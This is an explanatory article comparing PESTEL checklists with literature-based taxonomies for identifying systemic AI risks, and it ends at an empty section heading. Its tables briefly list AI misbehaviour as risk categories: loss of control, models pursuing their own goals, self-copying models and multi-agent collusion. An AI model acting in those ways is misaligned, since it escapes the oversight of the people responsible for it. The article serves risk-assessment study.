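# PESTEL checklists and taxonomies for identifying systemic AI risks

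## What PESTEL checklists, risk taxonomies and systemic risk are

A team that assesses what an AI model could do to a society must first list what could go wrong. It has no complete list to compare with its own, so it cannot tell what it has missed. Checklists and taxonomies are two common aids that are meant to keep people from overlooking a whole area of risk. A checklist is a list of headings or items to go through when looking for risks. PESTEL is a well-known checklist with six headings for the surroundings of an organisation, a policy or a technology: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. A taxonomy is an ordered set of defined categories for sorting risks.

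Systemic risk, in the broad sense, is the risk of large-scale harm to a society, an economy or a market. European law defines the term more narrowly, and finance has an older definition. A team using the legal definition will look for different things from a team using the financial one.

### Risk identification and its techniques

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines on managing risk, divides risk assessment into three steps (ISO, 2018). The first is risk identification, in which people find, recognise and describe the risks. In risk analysis, they work out causes, consequences and likelihood, and assess how well existing controls perform. In risk evaluation, they compare the results with the criteria they have set and decide whether to act. ISO adds that the process is iterative in practice, so a team may return to identification when an analysis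 turns up something new.

The order matters because later steps cannot easily make up for risks missed during identification. A team can correct a badly wrong likelihood estimate when better data arrives, but it has no estimate to correct for a risk that nobody wrote down. Evaluation will not expose the omission either, since it covers only the risks already on the list.

ISO wrote its guidelines for organisations, so they cover risks that might help or prevent an organisation achieving its objectives. A harm to outsiders that does not otherwise affect the organisation counts only if the organisation has made avoiding it an objective. By contrast, *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without reference to anyone's objectives.

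The usual reference for the techniques themselves is *Risk management* (2019), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 31010, which catalogues about forty of them. Checklists, classifications and taxonomies share one of the five entries under "identifying risk". Two other entries are failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the components of a system and ask how each might fail, and hazard and operability studies, which examine a planned or existing process in a structured way. Both need a design to work from, and no such design exists for a society, which is one reason people who study society-wide risks fall back on lists of domains. The remaining two entries are scenario analysis and the structured what-if technique, a workshop method built on "what if" questions.

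Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010* (2021), an identical national adoption of IEC 31010, includes a table that describes checklists and taxonomies as "lists based on experience or on concepts and models". According to the table, they need a lot of information to develop but little to use, require low to moderate expertise, and apply to projects, departments and individual processes. A list meant to cover what AI might do to a whole society goes far beyond that scope.

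Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, asked which established risk assessment techniques could help companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They collected more than a hundred techniques, starting with IEC 31010 and adding others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They discarded techniques that apply only to business risks, neglect improbable catastrophes or aim at human reliability in routine tasks, along with many developed for hardware. Three of the remaining ten are for identifying risks: scenario analysis, the fishbone method, and risk typologies and taxonomies.

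Scenario analysis reasons forward. A group picks a few driving forces, such as the number of competing AI companies and the approach of regulators, combines them into several plausible futures, and looks for the risks in each. The fishbone method reasons backward. The group writes an undesired event at the head of a diagram, draws categories of cause as the bones, and asks "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. It is only as good as its bones: if the group leaves out a category of causes, it will probably leave out the causes in it too. (IEC files the fishbone method under finding causes, a step after identification. Koessler and Schuett count it as identification because they treat the source of a risk as something to find in its own right.)

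A taxonomy arranges risks that people have already identified, and the arrangement can expose gaps. In one example from Koessler and Schuett, researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe into a grid, by the technical source of the problem and the path to disaster. Two of the six cells were empty, which showed the researchers where to look next. Both concerned catastrophes that arise from several AI systems interacting. Koessler and Schuett also look for gaps in a 2018 classification of global catastrophic risks by Avin and colleagues, in which weaponisation is the only catastrophic risk from AI. By recombining its categories, they identify the further risk that food chains break down once they depend entirely on AI systems that people trust too readily.

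A grid of this kind can reveal only gaps along its own dimensions, so a risk that depends on a third feature leaves no empty cell. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that a fully comprehensive taxonomy is rarely possible in practice, and they advise companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk. (Strictly, a typology is based on concepts and a taxonomy on empirical data, but most people call both taxonomies.) They still recommend the technique strongly, one grade above the other two techniques. They base their claim that taxonomies help to avoid blind spots, the real risks that a search fails to find, on the IEC standard, which reflects the settled opinion of practitioners rather than a test.

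IEC treats checklists as a way of finding risks, while Koessler and Schuett discuss them under evaluation, as questionnaires for recurring decisions such as whether to publish a piece of research. These uses overlap, because the questions on such a form also help people notice risks they had not thought of. Koessler and Schuett note that checklists tend to miss "unknown unknowns". Open-ended prompts help with this, but they require more expertise from the person answering. PESTEL is very open-ended, because it provides only six headings and participants have to supply nearly everything that goes under them.

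### How PESTEL came to AI risk

PESTEL began as a tool for company strategists. Histories of the method usually start with *Scanning the Business Environment*, published in 1967 by Francis Aguilar, a professor at Harvard Business School. The basic version, PEST, has four headings: political, economic, social and technological. Later users mostly added to it. STEEP adds an environmental heading, and PESTEL, also written PESTLE, adds an environmental and a legal one. STEEPLED even includes demography. Military planners use a similar list called PMESII-PT, whose headings include infrastructure, information and time. No theory fixes the number of headings at six. People have lengthened or altered the list to suit what they were planning, so someone who adopts PESTEL for AI is using headings that others chose for other purposes.

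PESTEL was a tool for examining how a firm's surroundings affect it, and all its headings traditionally covered influences in that direction. The political heading covered tax policy, trade restrictions and government stability, and the economic one covered growth, inflation and interest rates. Social factors included the population's age distribution and attitudes to careers, while technological factors included research activity, automation and the pace of change. The environmental heading covered weather and climate, which matter most to businesses such as farming, tourism and insurance, and the legal one covered employment, consumer and antitrust law.

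ISO's guidelines give such factors the same role. They list very similar factors, plus cultural, regulatory and financial ones, as part of an organisation's external context. The organisation is supposed to examine that context before it identifies any risks.

A firm uses the PESTEL headings to ask how each domain will affect it, for example how interest rates will affect its sales or whether storms will damage its warehouses. AI risk work often asks instead how AI affects each domain, for example how it will affect wages or how much electricity and water data centres use. This work uses headings originally meant for describing a firm's surroundings to search for harms.

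The reversal is awkward for the "Technological" heading, because the technology is now the thing under study rather than part of its surroundings. One person may use the heading for faults in the model itself and another for its effects on other technologies, such as the security of software. The original direction, from surroundings to developer, also still matters. Competition between companies is part of an AI developer's surroundings, and Koessler and Schuett single out competitive pressure as a reason why developers might cut corners on safety. A scan limited to AI's effects on the economy could miss that pressure. Anyone who uses PESTEL for this purpose should say whether they are looking for AI's effects on its surroundings, the effects of those surroundings on AI, or both.

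### Systemic risk in European law and in finance

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model's developer through the businesses that build on the model to their customers.

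Each condition excludes some risks that are systemic in the broad sense. A face-recognition system that hundreds of police forces buy might do harm on a very large scale, but it falls outside the Act's definition because it performs only one task. The threshold for "high-impact capabilities" also rises as models improve, since the phrase refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. Read literally, the definition could stop covering a risk once newer models overtook the one that posed it, even if that model could still do just as much harm.

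For examples one has to go to the Act's preamble. In the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, lawmakers mention major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. They go on to risks that international discussions had already picked out:

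- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent;
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

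The recital presents its examples as open-ended, and they would make an untidy checklist because they mix harms, such as major accidents, with risk sources, which are conditions from which harms may follow, such as a model's ability to copy itself. The examples also overlap. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would fit under cyber capabilities, critical infrastructure and disruption of critical sectors, so two people could easily file it in different places. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, instead sets out four broad categories of systemic risk for the largest platforms and search engines to examine: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and harms to minors and to well-being.

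Finance has long used "systemic risk" differently, to mean the danger that one failure spreads through connections until the whole system stops working. For example, a bank fails and cannot repay the banks that lent to it. Those banks sell assets to raise cash, which lowers prices and puts other institutions that hold the same assets in trouble. Even an unremarkable bank can start this process, because the extent of the damage depends on who owes what to whom and how many institutions hold the same assets.

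The EU AI Act traces systemic risk to a different source, a model's capabilities. According to *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The two senses overlap, since a bank supervisor would recognise the chain reaction at the end of Recital 110, and the value chain condition also concerns spread. But along a value chain, risk spreads outward from one model to the products that rely on it, whereas trouble in a banking crisis passes between institutions and can return to where it started.

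The definition a team uses affects what it searches for. A team using the Act's definition would naturally examine one leading model at a time. If it used the financial sense, it would also ask what happens if thousands of firms hand the same kind of decision to a few ordinary models, and the models all make the same mistake in the same week.

### Three meanings of "comprehensive"

People who draw up a list of risks would like it to be comprehensive, and they can mean at least three things by that.

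In the most modest sense, a checklist is complete if every category has an entry. Anyone can check this by reading the list. The matching measure is coverage, the share of categories in a stated reference list that a framework or a set of findings addresses. This sense matters for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy drawn from the existing literature, because a risk with no category is hard to file. But full coverage is easy to reach if the categories are broad. A scheme that divides all harms into "economic" and "other" leaves nothing out, but it would not help anyone find risks. A category can also have an entry even if the search for risks in it was not thorough. A team that writes "job losses" under "economic" has filled that category, but may never have considered that thousands of firms could make the same mistake in the same week.

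"Comprehensive" can also mean that the search has found every real risk. Most people want this, but nobody can confirm it without a complete list of risks to check against, and no such list exists. It can be refuted if a second team finds a new risk or an unlisted harm occurs. Studies can therefore show that one method finds more risks than another, but not that either has found them all.

It can also mean that the search has found every severe risk. A list could omit many minor harms and still meet this standard, which suits the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with its short list of severe risks. But severity is worked out in the analysis, so a team that searches only for severe risks has to guess at severity beforehand and may throw out a risk that looks minor on its own. Koessler and Schuett give the example of an AI company that expects financial difficulties and may be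 tempted to reduce its safety efforts. On most lists, the company's finances would count as an ordinary business risk, and a team searching for catastrophes would overlook them.

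## The case for scanning six domains of society

People who favour PESTEL start from society rather than AI. A society has a government, an economy, laws and a natural environment whether or not anyone builds AI, so PESTEL's headings do not depend on what people already know about how AI fails.

The main argument for PESTEL is that its categories don't depend on known AI failures. People who work from a list of failures such as biased outputs, invented facts and leaked personal data will mostly find ways for the model to go wrong. But some large-scale harms could come from models that work exactly as intended. Suppose AI did the work of a country's junior accountants well and cheaply. Tests of the model would show no fault, yet employment and income tax receipts might fall, and ten years later firms might have nobody to promote to senior posts. Someone who has to write something under "economic"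 and "political" has much more reason to think about tax receipts than someone working through a list of model failures.

The headings may also force members of a group to think beyond the sphere in which they usually reason, such as the technological or the economic. In *Teaching scenario planning*, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin draw on their work with business students and top managers to criticise PEST on several counts, but they accept that it may have this benefit.

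PESTEL is also practical. The same six headings work for a new drug, a railway or an AI model that nobody has built yet, and people can learn to use them in minutes. The UK Government Office for Science wrote *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) partly for people with little or no experience of its methods. The headings are also part of ordinary government practice. According to *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*, an archived blog post from the Government Analysis Function, the UK civil service's network of analysts, analysts monitor the six domains for "weak signals", meaning emerging issues that could become important.

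Although the method takes little training, participants may need broad knowledge to use it well. GO-Science warns that they may not have come across a wide enough range of developments, and suggests bringing in outside experts or a list researched beforehand. For example, a group that knows nothing about water supply will have less to put under the environmental heading, however well it follows the instructions.

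### From a scoping question to a scored list

GO-Science describes twelve tools and uses PESTEL mainly in two of them, horizon scanning and driver mapping. Horizon scanning is the systematic collection of signs of change. Driver mapping is a workshop in which a group lists and ranks "drivers", the forces behind change. A team can use the two tools one after the other.

Both start from a scoping question, which sets the boundaries and the time frame. GO-Science gives the example of a team that could study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If it chooses the car, it will probably miss wider changes in how people get around. The time frame should extend past the next election, to ten or twenty years or more. The headings can't fully make up for a question that is too narrow. For AI, a narrow question would be "What could go wrong with this bank's loan-screening model?" A broad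 one would be "What could happen to lending if most banks let AI screen applications?"

In horizon scanning, up to about ten people each write a one-page note a week on something they have read or heard, which produces some sixty notes in six weeks. On the form, GO-Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024), they rate the scale of the impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5, and record the time horizon and PESTEL category. The organisers count the notes in each category to check that the team is not concentrating on one aspect, such as technology, which is the toolkit's own example. A team studying AI would benefit from keeping this count. GO-Science also tells people to include ideas even if they seem irrelevant at first.

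GO-Science's facilitator worksheet, *Driver Mapping* (2024), sets aside just under two and a half hours for the workshop. Participants form groups of four to ten, and each group can take one or two headings, which reduces overlap and ensures that someone covers every domain. They write one driver on each sticky note, as a short phrase that includes the direction of change, such as "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". Nobody criticises ideas during this stage, because the aim is quantity. The groups then present their notes to each other, which may prompt more drivers.

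Next, each group places its notes on a chart with importance on one axis and certainty on the other, clustering related notes as it goes, and marks three to five priorities. The position of a driver determines what happens to it:

- important and certain: act on it now;
- important but uncertain: research it, or build scenarios around it;
- less important and uncertain: keep track of it;
- less important and certain: set it aside for the moment.

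In ISO's terms, a group that scores its notes has moved from risk identification to risk analysis. The six PESTEL headings are most useful during identification. Even for sorting the notes, GO-Science finds it "often more interesting" to group them by themes that emerge from the notes than by PESTEL heading.

GO-Science organised its work on AI itself around other dimensions. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures built from six "critical uncertainties": AI capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. An earlier set of scenarios, from 2023, used five uncertainties. GO-Science and more than seventy experts gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed combinations whose outcomes could not plausibly occur together, which left 13, and the experts voted for the final five.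 For the 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and separated labour displacement from adoption.

The uncertainties began as factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain, which is one corner of the driver-mapping chart. PESTEL may therefore have helped to gather candidates, but its headings do not structure the final list. None of the six uncertainties is environmental or legal. Energy appears as a possible limit on AI and law as a barrier to adoption, so both are treated more as influences on AI than as areas AI could harm. GO-Science calls the framing "deliberately techno-political" and acknowledges that the uncertainties do not explicitly focus on societal impacts, although the narratives cover some of these impacts under adoption and labour displacement. It suggests that policymakers add more on job quality, loneliness, inequality and education.

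PESTEL's social heading is meant to cover these subjects, which is a reason to use it. But the AI-specific dimensions cover questions that most people would not think of when prompted with the word "technological", such as whether AI will remain controllable and how far open models will lag behind closed ones. GO-Science wanted scenarios for testing policies, and a team that wants a list of risks might reasonably choose differently.

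### One loan-screening model at many banks

Suppose most banks in a country buy the same AI model to screen loan applications. A team scanning for harms could turn each heading into a question and might produce the following list.

| Domain | Question | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Who gains power over lending? | A foreign government orders the vendor to cut off the country's banks. Ministers press the vendor to favour certain regions. |
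| Economic | Who gains or loses money? | Sound small firms lose access to credit and close. The vendor raises its price once the banks have dismissed their own loan officers. |
| Social | How does the model treat different groups? | The model learns from past decisions and refuses more people from some neighbourhoods. |
| Technological | What could break or come under attack? | An update introduces an error. Fraudsters learn which answers the model rewards. |
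| Environmental | What does the model assume about land and climate? | The model relies on old records of losses and keeps approving mortgages on land that now floods. |
| Legal | What rights do people have, and who is liable? | Banks cannot explain a refusal to an applicant who has a right to an explanation. Bank and vendor blame each other for errors. |

The list is useful because people testing the model for bias and errors would probably not have thought of flooded land or dismissed loan officers.

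Now suppose an update makes the model misread the income of self-employed people, and every bank installs it in the same week. The fault is technological, and the closure of businesses that cannot borrow is economic. If many of the self-employed belong to one immigrant community, the harm is also social. Complaints to the courts would be legal, and demands for a government rescue would be political. A group could record part of this under any of these five headings, but no heading specifically covers the reason the harm is so large, which is that the banks share a model.

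Suppose each bank wrongly refuses one sound applicant in twenty. If the banks make their errors independently, a sound applicant who tries three banks will be refused by all three once in 8,000 cases (20 × 20 × 20). If all three use the same model and the same data about the applicant, this happens once in twenty. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so a bank that checks only its own decisions will see no difference. Wrongful approvals would be just as hard to spot. All the banks would approve the same kind of bad loan and lose money at the same time, which is systemic risk in the financial sense.

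The workshop format can make risks that span several domains even harder to spot. If each group takes only one or two headings, the groups' discussions overlap less, and somebody has to notice afterwards that notes from five groups describe the same event.

### Four assessors and 72 items

*Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) is a practical example of a PESTEL scan of AI. Climate services turn climate data into information people can use to make decisions, for example about flood preparation, farming or insurance. The researchers worry that public climate services are coming to depend on AI models and computing facilities that private companies own.

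One grid for AI in climate services combines three layers (data, model and infrastructure) with the six PESTEL headings. Each combination has a risk and an opportunity both "upstream", where mostly public bodies produce the basic climate data, and "downstream", where mostly private firms tailor the data to their customers, which gives 72 items in total. The grid uses PESTEL to cover both the service's effects on its surroundings and their effects on the service. For example, the environmental heading includes the energy that AI consumes, and the political heading includes shifts in public priorities.

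Four assessors independently scored the items from 1 to 4. A risk scored 1 constrains a climate service in a way that is cheap to fix. A risk scored 2 limits who can use the service or how far they can rely on it, a 3 means damage that is slow and costly to undo, and a 4 means the service fails permanently. Opportunity scores range from modest strengthening of a service to a new generation of services.

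The political heading had the highest mean scores, at 3.00 for risks and 3.13 for opportunities. Legal and environmental risks scored lowest, both at 1.88. Downstream, the economic heading was the only one where risks outweighed opportunities, mainly because services depend on proprietary models and nobody has settled who is liable for AI errors. So the scan led a group of climate specialists to consider contracts and liability, as supporters of PESTEL would hope.

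The assessors disagreed widely about how serious the items were. Larosa and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement, which is how far people who score the same items independently reach the same result, in several ways. One was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among the scores with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

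Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the version they used, a gap of two points between assessors counts four times as much as a gap of one. Alpha came to 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.33, so the assessors disagreed about three quarters as much as chance would predict. By the convention that Larosa and colleagues cite, scores are reliable from 0.80, and from 0.667 they support tentative conclusions. (They also report an alpha of 0.90 for scores with a minus sign for risks and a plus sign for opportunities. That figure is high largely because the grid had already fixed which items were risks.)

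The intraclass correlation coefficient gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than differences between the assessors. For a single assessor it was 0.26, so about a quarter of the variation in one person's scores reflected the items, and the rest came from that person's severity or leniency and other inconsistencies. It rose to 0.58 for the mean of all four assessors because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks. Larosa and colleagues describe the overall agreement as "moderate". By their thresholds, that fits the mean of four, but a single assessor's reliability is poor.

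All four assessors gave the same score to only 4 of the 72 items. On 42 items their scores differed by two points or more, and on two items one assessor chose the lowest possible score and another the highest. The paper calls the mean of their scores the consensus score, but a mean can hide such disagreements.

All four assessors were the paper's authors. People who planned a study together might be expected to agree more than strangers, so outsiders could well have disagreed even more. The statistics also cover only the severity of the items. The assessors scored a fixed list, and nobody tested whether four people working separately would have come up with the same risks. The researchers designed the grid to have an item in every cell, so it is comprehensive only in that no category is empty. They call the list "non-exhaustive, but representative" and say that a larger pool of assessors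 would help. By the standard formula for averaging scores, about nine equally consistent assessors would raise the reliability of the mean to 0.75, where the paper's "good" range begins, but more assessors would not add missing risks to the list.

If only one person scores the notes from a scan and the team sets aside those with low scores, the notes that remain will depend heavily on who did the scoring.

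### Do the headings separate what belongs together?

Larosa and colleagues note that the PESTEL dimensions are not independent. Management researchers have long criticised such lists for neglecting this. *The role of scenario planning in exploring the environment* (Burt, Wright and colleagues, 2006) reviews the main studies of how managers understand their surroundings and the leading North American and European strategy textbooks. It discusses the limitations of the approaches found there, including PEST and its derivatives, and proposes scenario planning instead.

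In *Teaching scenario planning*, Wright and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, object that the categories are too generic and do not help people understand how factors depend on each other or how change unfolds. Once an uncertainty under one heading is resolved, the outcome often affects factors under other headings, setting off a chain of effects that a list cannot record. In the loan example, the harm spreads this way from a software update to credit, and then to the courts and the government.

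They also say that PEST seldom produces new insights, because people write down general points they already know. If that is right, it weakens the main argument for the headings, which is that they prompt people to consider unfamiliar areas. O'Brien (2004), whose work Wright and colleagues discuss, provides some evidence. She looked back on fifteen years of teaching scenario planning to over a thousand participants at Warwick Business School, and found that when participants used PEST, they regularly stressed economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates instead of giving the four headings equal attention. This evidence is limited because it comes from teachers' and consultants' experience with business problems, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how narrow the students' ideas would have been with no headings at all.

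Defenders of PESTEL can reply that the list is only a first pass, and its critics use such lists that way themselves. Wright and colleagues begin their exercises with PEST or a longer version. In one exercise, six students working on health and education in sub-Saharan Africa listed 81 factors under such headings. They put the factors on a wall and spent about an hour rearranging them into eight clusters that cut across the headings. The only rule was that arrows showing cause and effect or order in time had to connect all the factors in a cluster.

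Other users of domain lists also treat them as a starting point. In a Futures Wheel, a group writes a change in the middle of a chart and repeatedly asks what follows from it. GO-Science suggests using PESTEL to help identify the immediate impacts, then working outward from each one. In the European Commission's *Futures Wheel* worksheet, each participant adds one or two impacts under every STEEP heading before the group considers what those impacts would trigger.

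An analysis can also keep the PESTEL headings and show the links between them. Collins's business-school thesis, *Is there a better way to analyse the business environment?*, proposes diagrams in which each box has a PESTEL label and arrows show causal links. In one diagram, pollution from cars (environmental) leads through public concern (social) and political will (political) to a shift towards low-emission vehicles (economic). In an experiment, business students found such a diagram more logical and convincing than the same information as text, but the experiment found no strong evidence that they remembered it better. It did not test whether drawing the arrows helps people find more risks.

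The first-pass reply holds as long as the team does the second pass and has the right notes to work from. In the loan example, a group can connect its notes only if someone has written down that most banks buy the same model. That fact harms nobody in itself, so a team that asks only what harm AI could do may never record it. A team that also asks about drivers, as in the toolkit, is more likely to.

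The note about the shared model could still get lost. It describes something certain that looks unimportant on its own, so a group that scores each note separately might set it aside before anyone connects it to the faulty update. In GO-Science's workshop, people cluster notes while placing them on the chart. Wright and colleagues have their students form the clusters first, then rank whole clusters by impact and predictability, keeping every factor inside them. Their order is safer when searching for systemic risks.

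## The case for one comprehensive taxonomy built from the literature

In the loan example, no PESTEL heading prompts a group to write down that most banks buy the same model. AI researchers have described this danger, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", so a team that starts from their published work does not have to think of it on its own.

The main attraction of a taxonomy built from the literature is that it should miss fewer risks than any of the lists it merges. Many people have spent years looking for what could go wrong with AI, each within their own specialty. A privacy lawyer writes about leaked data, an economist about wages, and a computer scientist about models that pursue the wrong goal.

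Merging lists helps most with risks that few authors mention. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compared 72 published lists and found that only two cover AI welfare, the concern that some AI systems might become able to suffer and deserve protection. A taxonomy that merged all 72 lists would include this concern, while ten lists picked at random would miss it about three times in four.

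A merged taxonomy can also give everyone the same definitions. As Slattery and colleagues point out, "privacy" sometimes means that a model does not leak personal details from its training data and sometimes freedom from government surveillance. A company and a regulator could agree to prioritize privacy and then work on different problems.

### From 1,781 documents to 13 systemic risks

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to systemic risk. It adopts the EU AI Act's definition but interprets it as covering large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, so the taxonomy is closer to the broad sense of "systemic risk" than to the legal one.

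The team searched three academic databases for documents that mention AI together with an exact phrase such as "catastrophic risk", "systemic harm" or "societal impact". In a trial, about 25% of the documents this search found were relevant, compared with 13% for a search that let the words appear separately. The full search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and settled their disagreements by discussion, which left 112 documents. A closer check reduced these to 86. The team then skimmed the 86, noted the risks and risk sources in them, and arrived at 13 categories of risk.

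| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acts against human interests, through misaligned goals or loss of control |
| Democracy | Democratic processes and trust in institutions erode |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias arise or worsen on a large scale |
| Economy | Labour markets, wealth distribution or the financial system suffer disruption |
| Environment | AI adds to pollution and climate change |
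| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of human rights and freedoms |
| Governance | AI changes too fast, and is too complex, for effective oversight |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and AI that can suffer |
| Information | AI distorts communication and what people can know |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships |
| Power | Military, economic or political power becomes concentrated |
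| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI makes nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons more effective or more prone to failure |

Uuk and colleagues list 50 sources of systemic risk separately from the risks themselves. They base this distinction on the AI Act's definition of risk and use the distinction to sort the examples in Recital 110, which mixes the two. For instance, they count major accidents as risks, and a model's reach and autonomy as sources.

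The distinction is useful because sources and harms rarely match one to one. Opaque models can make it harder to spot discrimination and to notice that a trading system is about to fail. People who want to prevent a harm usually have to act on its source. A separate list of sources can also include the banks' shared model, which harms nobody by itself. At least three of the 50 sources describe it: algorithmic monoculture, common platforms that become single points of failure, and dependence on particular providers.

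The lists of risks and sources overlap in places. Weak governance is listed as a risk, but "rapid development outpacing regulation" is listed as a source. Arms races fall under the security risk, while competition between nations for superiority in AI is a source. Both lists are alphabetical, and only some of the descriptions hint at which sources contribute to which risks.

Uuk and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a first version. They covered only English documents, chose their search terms after a brief, informal reading of the field, and included much work that had not been peer reviewed. They also took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, so a category on their list shows only that academics have discussed the risk.

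### How 74 frameworks became 24 subdomains

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger and covers AI risks of every size, including harms to a single person. A team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland has maintained it since August 2024. It drew on 43 frameworks at first, and the 2026 version draws on 74.

For the original search, the team collected 17,288 records from academic databases, citations and experts. They used software that learns from the reviewers' decisions and puts the most promising records first. Two reviewers stopped when they were no longer finding relevant records, leaving 9,343 unread. When the software ranked a paper they already knew to be important several thousand places down, they switched to a different model, which ranked it among the first two. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Since then, the team has received 122 recommendations, mostly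 through experts and a public form, and accepted 31.

Slattery and colleagues copied every category and subcategory of risk from these frameworks, keeping as closely as they could to the original wording. This gave them 1,725 entries, often reported as 1,725 risks. The number of different risks is much smaller, because a broad entry such as "privacy risks" and a narrower one beneath it count separately, and the same risk appears in many frameworks. Some of the frameworks are also successive versions of one another, including three papers from 2021 to 2023 led by Weidinger of Google DeepMind.

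The team organized the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers sort a sample of entries into an existing taxonomy. They then look for themes among the entries that do not fit, change the categories to include them, and sort again until everything relevant has a place. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but the existing taxonomy influences the result.

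The team started the domain taxonomy, which covers what kind of hazard or harm a risk involves, from the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks. The first hundred entries included failures of the AI system itself, which didn't fit any of those areas, so the team added a seventh domain, along with subdomains for competitive pressure and failures of governance. Later they separated dangerous capabilities from misaligned goals, because a model can have one without the other. The other six domains still closely follow the original areas.

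The table lists the seven domains and 24 subdomains, with the percentage of frameworks that mention each.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security (67%) | Loss of privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) |
| Misinformation (47%) | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) |
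| Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction (52%) | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | Concentration of power (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
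| AI system safety, failures and limitations (78%) | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

The causal taxonomy describes how a risk comes about in three parts: entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and timing (before or after deployment). Each part has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Using a language model to write fake news, for example, counts as human, intentional and after deployment. The team adapted this scheme from a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy, which sorted the ways an AI could become dangerous by when and why they arise.

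Similar shares of the entries list AI systems (42%) and humans (38%) as the cause of the risk, but 62% concern risks after deployment and only 13% concern risks before it. Harm that an AI system causes intentionally before deployment accounts for less than 2% of entries. Categories with few entries can show researchers where to look next, as the empty cells in Google DeepMind's grid did. Slattery and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on deployed systems could hide threats from development itself, but they add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study.

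### What the coverage counts measure

The 74 frameworks each cover between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, and about 8 on average. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI, covers the most. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, also one of the 74, covers 18. Most of the six subdomains it lacks, such as fraud and toxic content, are harms that usually affect people one at a time.

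When the Repository first appeared, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks. That figure meant the framework missed seven of the 23 subdomains the Repository then listed. The best framework today misses four of 24, or 17%. The typical framework covered about a third of the subdomains in both versions.

Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks generally give only a partial picture, which supports the case for pooling them. But covering few subdomains is not always a fault. In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* announced a study of multi-agent risks, the dangers that arise when AI systems interact. The systems might fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude, for instance to keep prices high. The study covers one of the 24 subdomains because multi-agent risk is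 its only subject.

The counts are also partly circular, because the team built the list of 24 from the same frameworks it then measured against that list. The merged taxonomy was bound to cover more than any one of them. The counts are good evidence that published lists differ widely and that a company relying on one of them will probably omit risks that others include, but they can't measure how many real risks are missing from all the lists.

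Even a subdomain that counts as covered can leave out a risk. One of the 74 frameworks, by Coghlan and Parker, is entirely about harm to animals. The Repository has no category for animals, and its team recorded the framework under environmental harm, a subdomain whose definition mentions energy, materials and carbon. Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A design team could write something under all 24 and still not think about animals, which Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories do cover.

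### Causes among the effects

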